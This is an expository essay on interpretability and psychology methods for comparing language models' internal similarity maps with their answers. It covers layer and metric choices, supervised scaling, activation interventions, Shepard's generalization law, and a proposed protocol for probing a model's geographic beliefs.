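A model with 32 layers that reads a question of 20 tokens computes 640 hidden states. To draw an internal map of colors, a researcher has to pick a layer and a token, write a sentence for the color names to appear in, and choose a formula for distance, and each of these choices can change the map.

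The similarity formula alone can change which items are neighbors. Hidden states tend to point in roughly the same direction because they share a large component unrelated to the particular word. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, with A at (10, 1), B at (10, 3), C at (10, −0.5) and the average over the whole vocabulary at (10, 0).

| Measure | A and B | A and C | Closer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
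| Cosine similarity | 0.982 | 0.989 | C |
| Cosine similarity after subtracting the average | 1 | −1 | B |
| Ordinary distance | 2 | 1.5 | C |

Subtracting the average (centering) removes the shared component, so the cosine depends only on how the words differ from a typical word. Centering also changes the order of the pairs by similarity, so nonmetric scaling, which uses only that order, can't undo it. Schiekiera and colleagues centered their hidden states, which raised the variance their full regression explained from 50.3% to 58.7%.

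The match also depended on the context in which the words appeared. Forced-choice similarities correlated 0.46 with hidden states recorded in either task's instructions, but 0.35 with those from ordinary sentences. A fixed prompt probably helps by keeping the focus on the word, while 50 different sentences mix its senses and topics. Preparing the model for the task is a less likely explanation, because the consensus correlation rose even more, from 0.57 to about 0.80, and so did FastText's much lower correlation. The match with forced choice peaked about 30% of the way through the network when the noun was in a fixed prompt, and about 72% of the way through when it was in ordinary sentences.

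*Context Is King* (2026) tested eight models from the Gemma and Qwen families with prompts that specified how a set of items was related. In the more capable models, the arrangement of the hidden states followed that specification, both for days of the week, which have a familiar order, and for arbitrary tokens, which have none. The study covers at most twelve items at a time and one late layer. Within those limits, it shows that a prompt can determine an internal map that a researcher might otherwise take for a fixed property of the model.

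The effect of layer choice is clearest for perception. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra gave four open models short prompts such as "The description of the color given as" followed by a hex code. They recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer, computed cosine dissimilarities and scaled them in two dimensions. They compared each layer's map with a human map of the same items, for colors, pitches, tastes and emotions.

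In the early layers, the colors formed only fragments of a pattern. By the early-middle layers they lay on a ring much like the human color wheel, but the ring broke up toward the end of the network. In Qwen3 4B, the match for colors recovered briefly in the later layers before it declined. Pitches formed a smooth arc in the middle layers, which also became distorted later. Once the emotions were arranged by pleasantness and arousal, that arrangement stayed fairly stable through the later layers.

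The taste results show why one measure of agreement isn't enough. After Procrustes alignment, the models' taste maps looked much like the human one, but the correlation between the model and human dissimilarities was lower and varied erratically from layer to layer. With so few flavors, alignment can make even unrelated maps look similar.

The fading may occur because the last layers have to produce the next token, and two colors that look alike may call for different words. The study doesn't test this explanation. A researcher who recorded only the final layer could conclude that a model has no color wheel, even if the same model's ratings produce one. Reporting only the best layer could overstate the match, because with about thirty layers to choose from, one may resemble the human map by chance.

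### Humanlike hidden states, poor answers

Answers and hidden states can also differ in how well they match human judgments. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) used 2,539 word triplets. For each triplet, at least 17 people had judged which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, the reference word. The researchers tested 32 models in two ways. In one, they selected the word whose hidden state had the larger cosine similarity to that of the reference word. In the other, they asked the model the question in a prompt and used its answer. The table shows how often each choice agreed with the human majority, using the best layer for the hidden states. Chance agreement is 50%, and individual people agreed with the majority 82% of the time.

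| Model (instruction-tuned) | Hidden states | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82% | 83% |

The hidden states were about equally humanlike at every size, while the answers improved steeply as the models grew. Invalid replies made up at most 7% of the answers from the models in the table, so they explain little of the gap. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that small models may contain more knowledge than researchers can get out of them by asking.

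The hidden states of the smallest Qwen model contain the information that "cat" is closer to one word than to another, since a simple formula can extract it. But the researchers supplied the formula and chose the layer. To answer the question, the model has to make the comparison itself, and apparently it can't. For a model this small, a bad map drawn from its answers may reflect trouble with the task more than disorganized concepts.

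The same score doesn't imply the same choices either. Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states and its answers each matched the majority's choice on 82% of the triplets. If their mismatches fell on different triplets, they would match each other on only 64%. Sometimes the hidden states of many models differ from people's judgments in the same way. Most people said that "meow" is closer to "cat" than "rat" is, but "rat" was closer in the hidden states of every model that had not been instruction-tuned.

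### Supervised scaling: testing a shape chosen in advance

Ordinary MDS builds a map from the dissimilarities between items. When applied to hidden states, it can miss a shape that is there. Dates, for example, may lie on a circle in two or three directions out of several thousand, while the other directions carry grammar, names and everything else in the sentence. A map of the overall distances would mostly reflect those other directions.

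Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, reverse the procedure. The researcher first proposes a shape, and a program searches the hidden states for directions in which the items form it. Each item $i$ has a hidden state $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, such as a date expressed as a fraction of the year. The proposed shape is a formula $d$ for how far apart two labels should be. For a line, it is the difference between the labels, $\delta$. For a circle of radius 1, it is the straight-line distance between two points on the circle:

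$$d(y_i,y_j) = 2\sin\big(\pi\min(\delta,\,1-\delta)\big)$$

| | January 1 and April 1 | January 1 and July 1 | January 1 and December 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Circle | 1.41 | 2 | 0 |

The program then looks for a projection $W$, a table of numbers that turns each hidden state into a point in three dimensions, so that distances between the points match the proposed ones. It minimizes

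$$\sum_{i<j}\left(\lVert W(x_i-x_j)\rVert^2-d(y_i,y_j)^2\right)^2$$

With three numbers in $W$ for every number in the hidden state, the program can make a limited set of items fit almost any shape. A good fit to those items therefore means nothing, and Tiblias and colleagues judged each shape on items the program had not used. If $\hat x$ and $\hat y$ are the hidden states and labels of these held-out items, the stress is

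$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(\lVert W\hat x_i-W\hat x_j\rVert-d(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)^2}$$

The researchers compared seven shapes: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and separate clusters. They chose the shape with the lowest stress on held-out data. As a control, they shuffled the labels in one task. The fit became far worse, so the method doesn't find a proposed shape in just any data.

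The prompts described what three people did and when, and ended with a question the model had to answer with a name. When the question was who came first, dates formed a circle. Durations lay on a logarithmic line, as did frequencies, which ranged from daily to every few years. The best-fitting shapes were mostly the same in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and in Llama models from 3 to 70 billion parameters. For cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map.

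The shape depended on the question. After a prompt that listed birthdays and ended with "The only person born in spring is", the hidden states at the last token formed clusters instead of a circle. The question can't have changed the hidden states at the date itself, because these models process text from left to right and compute those states before they reach the question.

The method can only choose among the shapes a researcher proposes. Competing shapes often had similar stress values, so Tiblias and colleagues resampled their data 500 times to identify the best-fitting shape for each task. Resampling shows that the ranking doesn't depend on a few items, but it reuses the same prompts, so a tiny difference can be statistically significant without mattering much. They also suggest that a model may hold several arrangements of the same items at once, with no single correct shape.

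### Why a matching shape doesn't show that the model uses it

Two networks can give the same outputs but have different internal distances between items. For example, a small network might compute two internal numbers for each item, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and output their sum. If the internal numbers for items A, B and C are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the outputs are 0, 1 and 2, and A is closer to B than to C on the internal map. If we multiply $h_1$ by 10 and have the network divide it by 10 before adding, the outputs stay the same, but B moves to (10, 0) and A is now closer to C than to B.

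Two networks can therefore behave identically with different internal maps, or share the same map and behave differently if one adds the two numbers and the other subtracts them. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) derives this separation mathematically for networks with two linear layers and confirms it in simulations of nonlinear ones. It also shows that networks have much less freedom when their behavior has to survive random changes to their connections, and that their internal maps must then reflect the task. Real models may face similar pressures, which would make a match between maps more informative, but the match alone can't show whether they do.

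To test whether the model uses the structure, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the first-layer hidden states of dates and times, only in the directions that supervised scaling had identified. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell as the noise grew, even when they disturbed just two directions. The same noise in up to 100 randomly chosen directions had no detectable effect.

This shows that the model needs the information in those directions, but not that it needs the circle. Noise destroys the date however the dates are arranged, so a model that looked up each date in a list would fail in the same way. To test whether the shape matters, researchers have to move a hidden state from one place on the circle to another and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

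### Months on a circle, sums in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges the months in a circle and can answer questions such as "What is six months after August?", with 82% accuracy for intervals of up to twelve months. The model does not get the answer by starting at August and moving six steps around the circle, so the shape of a representation does not by itself show how a model uses it.

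The researchers tested this by running the model on two prompts and copying part of a hidden state from one run into the other. They copied only the directions that carry the result of the calculation, at layer 18 of 32, where the model combines the month with the number. When they copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February", the month that corresponds to 14, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model produced 14 (or, oddly, 114) more than 60% of the time and never produced a month.

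The most telling result is that the model represents sums differently even when they lead to the same month. Both 3 and 15 stand for March, so they are the same point on a circle of twelve months, but copying the activations for each into an addition problem made the model output different numbers. The model adds 6 and 8, for example, as it would in any other sum, and only then converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition to 28 of the layer's neurons, about 0.2% of those in its main processing block. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

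The model's activations do contain a circle of months, which is present throughout the network at the token for the month in the question. But at the last token, where the addition takes place, the circle appears only around layers 22 to 25, after the sum is finished. A researcher with only the map would have got the algorithm wrong. The result covers one model and questions that count forward. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model turns 14 into February, and the circle could still be involved in that step.

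### Moving hidden states along the curve

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), a second study of the same model with several of the same researchers, does find a role for the circle. The researchers asked similar questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and built a behavioral map from the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer. When the right answer is Friday, the model puts most of the probability on Friday and a little on Thursday and Saturday, so the map works much like the one psychologists drew from confusions between Morse code signals.

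To compare two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$, they used the Hellinger distance, which can be written as

$$d_H(p,q)=\sqrt{1-\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}}$$

Suppose the model always gives 80% to the right day and 10% to each of its neighbors. The distance between its answers for Friday and Saturday is then 0.66, for Friday and Sunday 0.95, and for Friday and Monday 1, the maximum. Direct distances therefore stop growing after a few days. Wurgaft and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve through the days in order and measured distances along the curve. They did the same with the hidden states at layer 28.

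| Correlation with distance along the behavioral curve | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance along the curve of hidden states | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Straight-line distance between hidden states | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

These correlations are weaker evidence of a match than they seem, because both curves pass through the items in the same known order. If the steps between neighboring items are similar in length along each curve, the distance between any two items is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them. The two sets of distances will then correlate whatever shape the curves have.

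The interventions are better evidence. The researchers replaced the hidden state for one day with a series of states leading to another day, for example from Monday to Thursday. When the series followed the curve, the most probable answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. When it followed the straight line across the ring, the probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day. States inside the ring therefore don't represent in-between days. Across the four tasks, answers along the straight line were about 2.8 times as far from the model's normal answers as those along the curve.

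Part of this success also follows from the method, because the curve runs through the average hidden states for Tuesday and Wednesday. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore ran the test in reverse. They specified a smooth series of answers and had a program search for hidden states that would produce them. The paths it found resembled the curve of hidden states much more than a straight line did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the curve, the paths scored 0.77 for weekdays and 0.75 for months, while the straight line scored 0.42 and 0.32. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24 for the straight line.

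The two studies are compatible because they intervened at different stages of the computation. Feucht and colleagues intervened at layer 18, where the model does the sum, and Wurgaft and colleagues at layer 28, where it has converted the sum into a day or month. The circle governs how the model turns the finished answer into probabilities, including which wrong answers are likely, but it doesn't perform the addition. Wurgaft and colleagues also note that their tasks are unusually favorable, because the possible answers are the concepts themselves, so the concepts' arrangement shows directly in the output.

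Neither intervention involved similarity judgments. Schiekiera and colleagues' own analysis is purely correlational, but they propose changing or removing particular activations and checking whether the similarities in a model's forced-choice answers shift as predicted. For example, a researcher could move the hidden state for August along the circle toward October and ask the model which of two months August is more like. If the answers changed in step with the position on the circle, the internal map would be part of what produces the map drawn from the answers.

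## Does a map of similarities show what a model believes about the world?

A map drawn from a model's similarity ratings does more than summarize them if it also predicts how the model answers different questions about the same items. Suppose the map places sparrows near finches and far from whales, and the model, when told that sparrows carry a certain parasite, predicts that finches carry it too but whales don't. The model probably uses the same way of organizing animals for both the ratings and the inference. This is the best argument that a map shows a model's beliefs, because having a belief consists largely of drawing inferences from it. Shepard's law of generalization, published in 1987, gives numerical predictions for such inferences.

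### The law of generalization

The law concerns a judge who learns that one item has a property and must decide whether another item has it too. The probability of extending the property falls roughly exponentially with the distance $d$ between the items on a map made by scaling:

$$g(d) = e^{-kd}$$

Here $k$ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. A judge who extends a property to an item one unit away half the time should do so a quarter of the time at two units and an eighth of the time at three.

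Shepard derived the law from an assumption about the world. *Concept Formation* quotes him as writing that an object that matters for survival "is always a member of a particular class", and he pictured each class as a region of the space. In *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, Shepard and Kannappan explain that the judge knows the region contains the first item, but not where the region lies or how large it is. On a line, a region of width $s$ that contains the first item also contains an item at distance $d$ with probability $(s-d)/s$, or zero if $d$ is larger than $s$. The table assumes that widths of 1, 2 and 4 are equally likely.

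| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Width 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Width 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average | 1 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

For any one width, the probability falls along a straight line. The average falls by a little more than half at each step, so its curve is close to exponential.

Nonmetric scaling makes Shepard's law testable because it assumes only that similarity decreases with distance, not how the curve is shaped. Shepard found the predicted shape in people for colors, speech sounds and Morse code signals, and in pigeons for colors. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports the same shape for bees judging their distance and direction from a landmark.

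A much larger test used 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) told 2,406 people that the animal in one picture had "enzyme X132" and asked how likely the animal in another was to have it. Psychologists call this a blank property because nobody knows anything about it. Exponential curves correlated 0.96 on average with the data, after correction for noise. Other curves that drop steeply and then level off looked much the same, so the evidence supports that general shape more strongly than an exact exponential.

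The researchers plotted each set of judgments against distances on a map made from those same judgments, so some decline with distance was almost inevitable. A stricter test would use distances from similarity ratings to predict the answers about enzymes. The two kinds of judgment correlated 0.71 for animals but only 0.36 for vegetables, so the predictions would probably work much better for animals.

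A researcher can ask a language model the same questions and check the shape of the curve. Huynh notes that Nosofsky's exemplar model uses an exponential curve for attributes that people judge separately and a bell-shaped curve for attributes that blend together, so both are worth fitting. The number of examples should matter too. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains (2017)* describes an extension of Shepard's theory in which people generalize more narrowly as they see more examples. If examples come from the region at random, each one is half as likely in a region twice as wide. One example therefore favors the narrower region by two to one, and three examples favor it by eight to one.

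### Teaching a model made-up facts

A model tested on real animals may already have read which ones share a property. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this by inventing eight entities with nonsense names and arranging them in a tree, where entities on the same branch shared invented properties. They mixed sentences stating these facts into the training text of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They also taught the models one extra property of a single entity and measured how likely the models were to attribute it to that entity's closest relative.

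The models gave this property a higher probability than comparable properties of more distant entities. The difference disappeared when the training text contained no shared properties. Clustering the hidden states of a model with a billion parameters recovered the whole tree after training but not before.

The same training therefore produced both the similarity inside the model and the inferences between items, as the argument from prediction requires. However, the researchers did not alter the hidden states to see whether the inferences changed. Larger models given the same data also extended the property less, which Sobotka and colleagues attribute to the models memorizing the facts one by one.

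These inferences also depend on more than similarity. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) found in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* that models were more likely to extend a property from one category to another, such as from birds to sparrows, when the second belonged to the first and the two were highly similar. Distance on a map doesn't distinguish a bat, which resembles a bird, from an unusual bird.

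### Which way is north?

A belief is about a proposition, but a map of similarities shows only how items relate to each other. For example, even a perfect map of cities made by scaling doesn't show which way is north, because scaling doesn't fix the map's rotation.

Opposite beliefs can even produce the same map. Suppose one judge thinks elephants are huge and mice are tiny, while another believes the sizes of all animals are exactly reversed. If both rate how similar the animals are in size, their ratings will be identical.

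Property fitting gives a map direction by bringing in an attribute from outside. The researcher looks up a value $a_i$ for each item, such as a city's latitude, and finds the coefficients that best predict it from the item's coordinates:

$$a_i \approx b_0 + b_1x_{i1} + b_2x_{i2}$$

The coefficients $b_1$ and $b_2$ define an arrow on the map that points toward higher values. Here are four imaginary cities:

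| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the map | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Latitude | 50 | 44 | 46 | 40 |

The best fit is $45 + 2x_1 + 3x_2$, which reproduces all four latitudes. North is therefore three units up for every two to the right.

Four cities are far too few for a good fit to mean much. Even if the coordinates were random, a regression on $k$ dimensions would explain on average $k/(n-1)$ of the variance in an attribute across $n$ items. On a two-dimensional map, that is 67% for four cities, 22% for ten and 8% for 25. The researcher should choose the attribute in advance, fit its arrow on some items and test it on others.

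A good fit shows that the ratings contain information about latitude. The researcher used latitudes from an atlas to identify the arrow's direction as north, so the fit doesn't show whether the model can identify it too. To test that, the researcher has to ask the model for the latitudes and compare its answers with the map.

### Dates and coordinates

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used a method closely related to property fitting on embedding models, which represent each text as a list of numbers. They took a few pairs of texts from opposite ends of a scale, such as early and late speeches, and added up the differences between the paired lists to get an axis. They then scored every text by how closely its list aligned with this axis.

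With place names alone, the scores correlated 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude. For State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, the scores put about 80% or 90% of the pairs in the right order, depending on the model.

These results may not show knowledge of time and space. In a test on news articles from 2020 to 2025, the method could order days that lay between its examples, but not days before or after them. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the axis follows changes in what people write about rather than time itself. The results for places have a similar problem. The method put the Statue of Liberty far from New York, perhaps because the statue has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

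### Circles from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show how much structure can come from counting words. Programs such as word2vec learn only from how often two words appear near each other. Their starting point is roughly a table with the entries

$$M_{ij} \approx \ln\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are how often each occurs at all. An entry is positive if the words appear together more often than chance would produce. Training has nearly the same effect as applying the last step of classical scaling to this table.

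Suppose the entries for the four seasons are:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Summer | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

This table has two nonzero eigenvalues, both equal to 2. The resulting coordinates are (1, 0) for winter, (0, 1) for spring, (−1, 0) for summer and (0, −1) for autumn, which lie on a circle in calendar order.

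The circle appears because each entry depends only on how far apart the two seasons are. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and prove that the coordinates of any cycle with this property are sines and cosines. They found the same symmetry for months in Wikipedia. Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them instead of a circle. Both shapes matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the hidden states of a large language model.

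The months still formed a circle in the right order when the researchers deleted the counts for months occurring together, so the circle does not require passages that list the months in order. Many other words are seasonal too. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but adding number words was not.

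On one interpretation, a map of similarities reflects the text a model was trained on rather than the world. Word2vec arranges the months in a circle, even though it can't answer questions and few people would say it has beliefs about the calendar. By this argument, the same circle in a language model isn't evidence of belief either.

On the other reading, the model learns the world's structure through text. "Ski" and "December" occur together in text because people ski in winter. A reader who had never seen snow could learn about the seasons from the same text, and we would call that learning about the world.

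A circular map of months reflects both the calendar and the way people write about months, because the writing follows the calendar. The two explanations predict different maps where writing and the world differ. The map of years may be such a case, because it is compressed for years that people write little about. A map that matches the facts where common word associations suggest something else is therefore much better evidence of knowledge than a circle of months.

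Karkada and colleagues prove their results only for word embeddings, and language models can do more than count word pairs. For example, "May" is ambiguous on its own, but when the prompt made clear that it meant the month, the arrangement of the months became more circular from one layer of a language model to the next.

### Countries and their values

The World Values Survey records people's views on religion, family, trust and politics in many countries, so it provides an outside standard for a map of countries. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) compared it with the hidden states of three models. They gave the models everyday scenarios set in 75 countries, averaged the hidden states for each country and computed the distances between countries. They then correlated these distances with the distances between survey answers for the 43 countries in both sources.

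Neighboring countries tend to have similar values, so location alone could make the two sets of distances match. To remove its influence, the researchers predicted both sets from the geographic distance between two countries and whether they are in the same region. They then correlated what these predictions left unexplained.

| Correlation with survey distances | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3.5 27B |
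|---|---|---|---|
| Layer chosen in advance | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| The same, without geography | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Best layer | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| The same, without geography | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Most of the match remains, so it doesn't come only from the models placing neighboring countries close together. Shared language, religion or wealth could still explain much of it. The scenarios may also have contributed, because Arif and colleagues based each country's scenarios on a description of its own customs, so countries with similar customs may have received similar scenarios. Using the same scenarios for every country would rule this out.

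### When answers change but the map doesn't

The same study shows that a map can be only loosely connected to what a model asserts. In one scenario, the model has to advise a host in Indonesia who has received a wrapped present from a guest. The documented custom is to open it later, but in some prompts the researchers falsely stated that Indonesians open gifts immediately.

Across all scenarios, such false statements cut the share of Llama's answers that matched the documented custom from 58% to 18%. But the map of Llama's internal distances between countries hardly changed. The distances with and without the false statements had a correlation of 0.96.

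Llama still had the correct information after seeing the false statement. In cases where it had answered correctly before, it did so only 26% of the time after seeing the statement, but 89% of the time when the researchers blocked its access to the statement inside the network. Whether Llama believed the true custom or the false one depends on whether belief means what a model asserts or what it can still retrieve, and the map doesn't settle which meaning to use.

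Training can also change whether a model's answers stay consistent with what it has learned. Arif and colleagues trained one version of Llama on correct answers about countries, and a second version on additional examples, including some that corrected false statements. The table shows how often the answers matched the documented customs.

| Version of Llama | Country named | False custom also stated |
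|---|---|---|
| Original | 59% | 17% |
| Trained on correct answers | 70% | 6% |
| Also trained on other prompts, including false statements | 70% | 85% |

The two trained versions do equally well when a prompt only names the country, but respond in opposite ways when someone contradicts them.

A persona can have a similar effect. If a prompt tells a model to answer as a French chef, the resulting map of foods shows the model's prediction of how a French chef would judge them. A prompt without a persona isn't neutral either. When Arif and colleagues named no country, the models' advice matched the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries.

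Ku and colleagues compare the effects of training to demand characteristics, cues that lead people to answer as they think the experimenter wants. A researcher can collect ratings under several personas and look for structure that appears under all of them. That structure is more likely to reflect how the model itself organizes the items, although training may have made some answers the same under every persona.

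### Good predictions from the wrong laws

An AI system can predict accurately with the wrong model of the world. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's laws should learn this easily, because the force depends only on the masses and the distance between them.

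The network predicted forces poorly. When the researchers searched for formulas that described its predictions, they found a different one for each sample of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law.

They found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello, whose preferred moves were legal about 90% of the time. In new tasks, these networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, rather than relying on the full position.

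In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit result to the network's design. The network received positions as thousands of separate tokens, with no indication of which were neighbors, and its internal map of space remained poor. A network given continuous coordinates and some noise during training learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When limited to the most recent positions, it represented forces, as Newton's theory does. Both approaches predict orbits, so the predictions alone don't show which one a network uses.

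Predicting held-out similarity ratings only tests the map on the task used to build it. To test whether the model believes a proposition, researchers need to ask it new questions whose answers depend on that proposition.

### A protocol for European cities

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model believes that Vienna lies east of Prague. Vienna is about two degrees of longitude further east, but many texts associate Prague with the East because Prague, unlike Vienna, belonged to the Eastern bloc during the Cold War. Similarly, Athens lies east of Warsaw, but Warsaw was the one in the Eastern bloc. The researcher picks 24 European cities that include several such pairs.

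The 24 cities form 276 pairs. The researcher asks the model to rate how similar the locations of two cities are on a scale from 1 to 9, starting a new conversation for each question. Asking about every pair in both orders and with three wordings takes 1,656 questions. The researcher sets aside a fifth of the pairs, which leaves about 80%, well over the 50% needed for 24 items in two dimensions under Spence and Domoney's rule.

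Before drawing a map, the researcher checks whether distances can represent the ratings. Reversing the order of a pair should change its rating no more than repeating the same question does. No city should be the nearest neighbor of more than five others, because that is the most a plane allows. If the ratings fail these checks, the researcher can't use a flat map to test the belief, but the failure is not evidence for or against the model holding it.

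If they pass, the researcher runs nonmetric scaling in two dimensions from many starting configurations. Stress should be far below the value of about 0.3 that random ratings of this many items produce, and the map should predict the order of the held-out pairs. A second map, made from word embeddings of the same names, shows how well a map based on word associations alone performs.

The researcher finds which direction on the map is east by fitting longitude to the positions of 16 cities, then uses that direction to estimate the longitudes of the other eight, which include Vienna and Prague. The estimates put Vienna further east than Prague, so if the model's beliefs match the map, it should give the same answer when asked.

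The researcher then asks new questions in separate conversations. Some are direct, such as which of the two cities lies further east. Others depend on the same fact without mentioning it, such as which city's sun reaches its highest point first. To test Shepard's law, the researcher asks about a blank property, such as how likely a soil bacterium called X132 is to be common around Vienna if it is common around Prague. The estimated likelihood should fall with distance on the map, steeply at first and then more slowly.

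Correct answers alone are weak evidence that the map and the model's answers have a common source, because both could be accurate for separate reasons. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence, and the researcher can find them by asking the model for each city's longitude, subtracting the true value, and doing the same with the longitudes estimated from the map. If the map and the model's answer both place a city too far east, the city's true location can't explain the agreement. The researcher should also repeat the questions under different personas, and after a false claim that Prague lies further east than it does.

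If the word embeddings predict the answers, including the mistakes, as well as the model's own map does, the ratings may reflect only word associations. If the answers reverse with each persona or false claim the model is given, it has no stable belief for the map to show, at least in the sense of what it asserts.

The clearest evidence against the claim that a similarity map shows what a model believes would be a map that correctly places Vienna east of Prague alongside answers that contradict it. The model might consistently answer that Prague is further east. Or it might answer that Vienna is further east but that the sun peaks first in Prague, even though it gets the same question about the sun right for Paris and Warsaw, where the order is obvious. In either case, the model would not be treating the order on the map as a fact.
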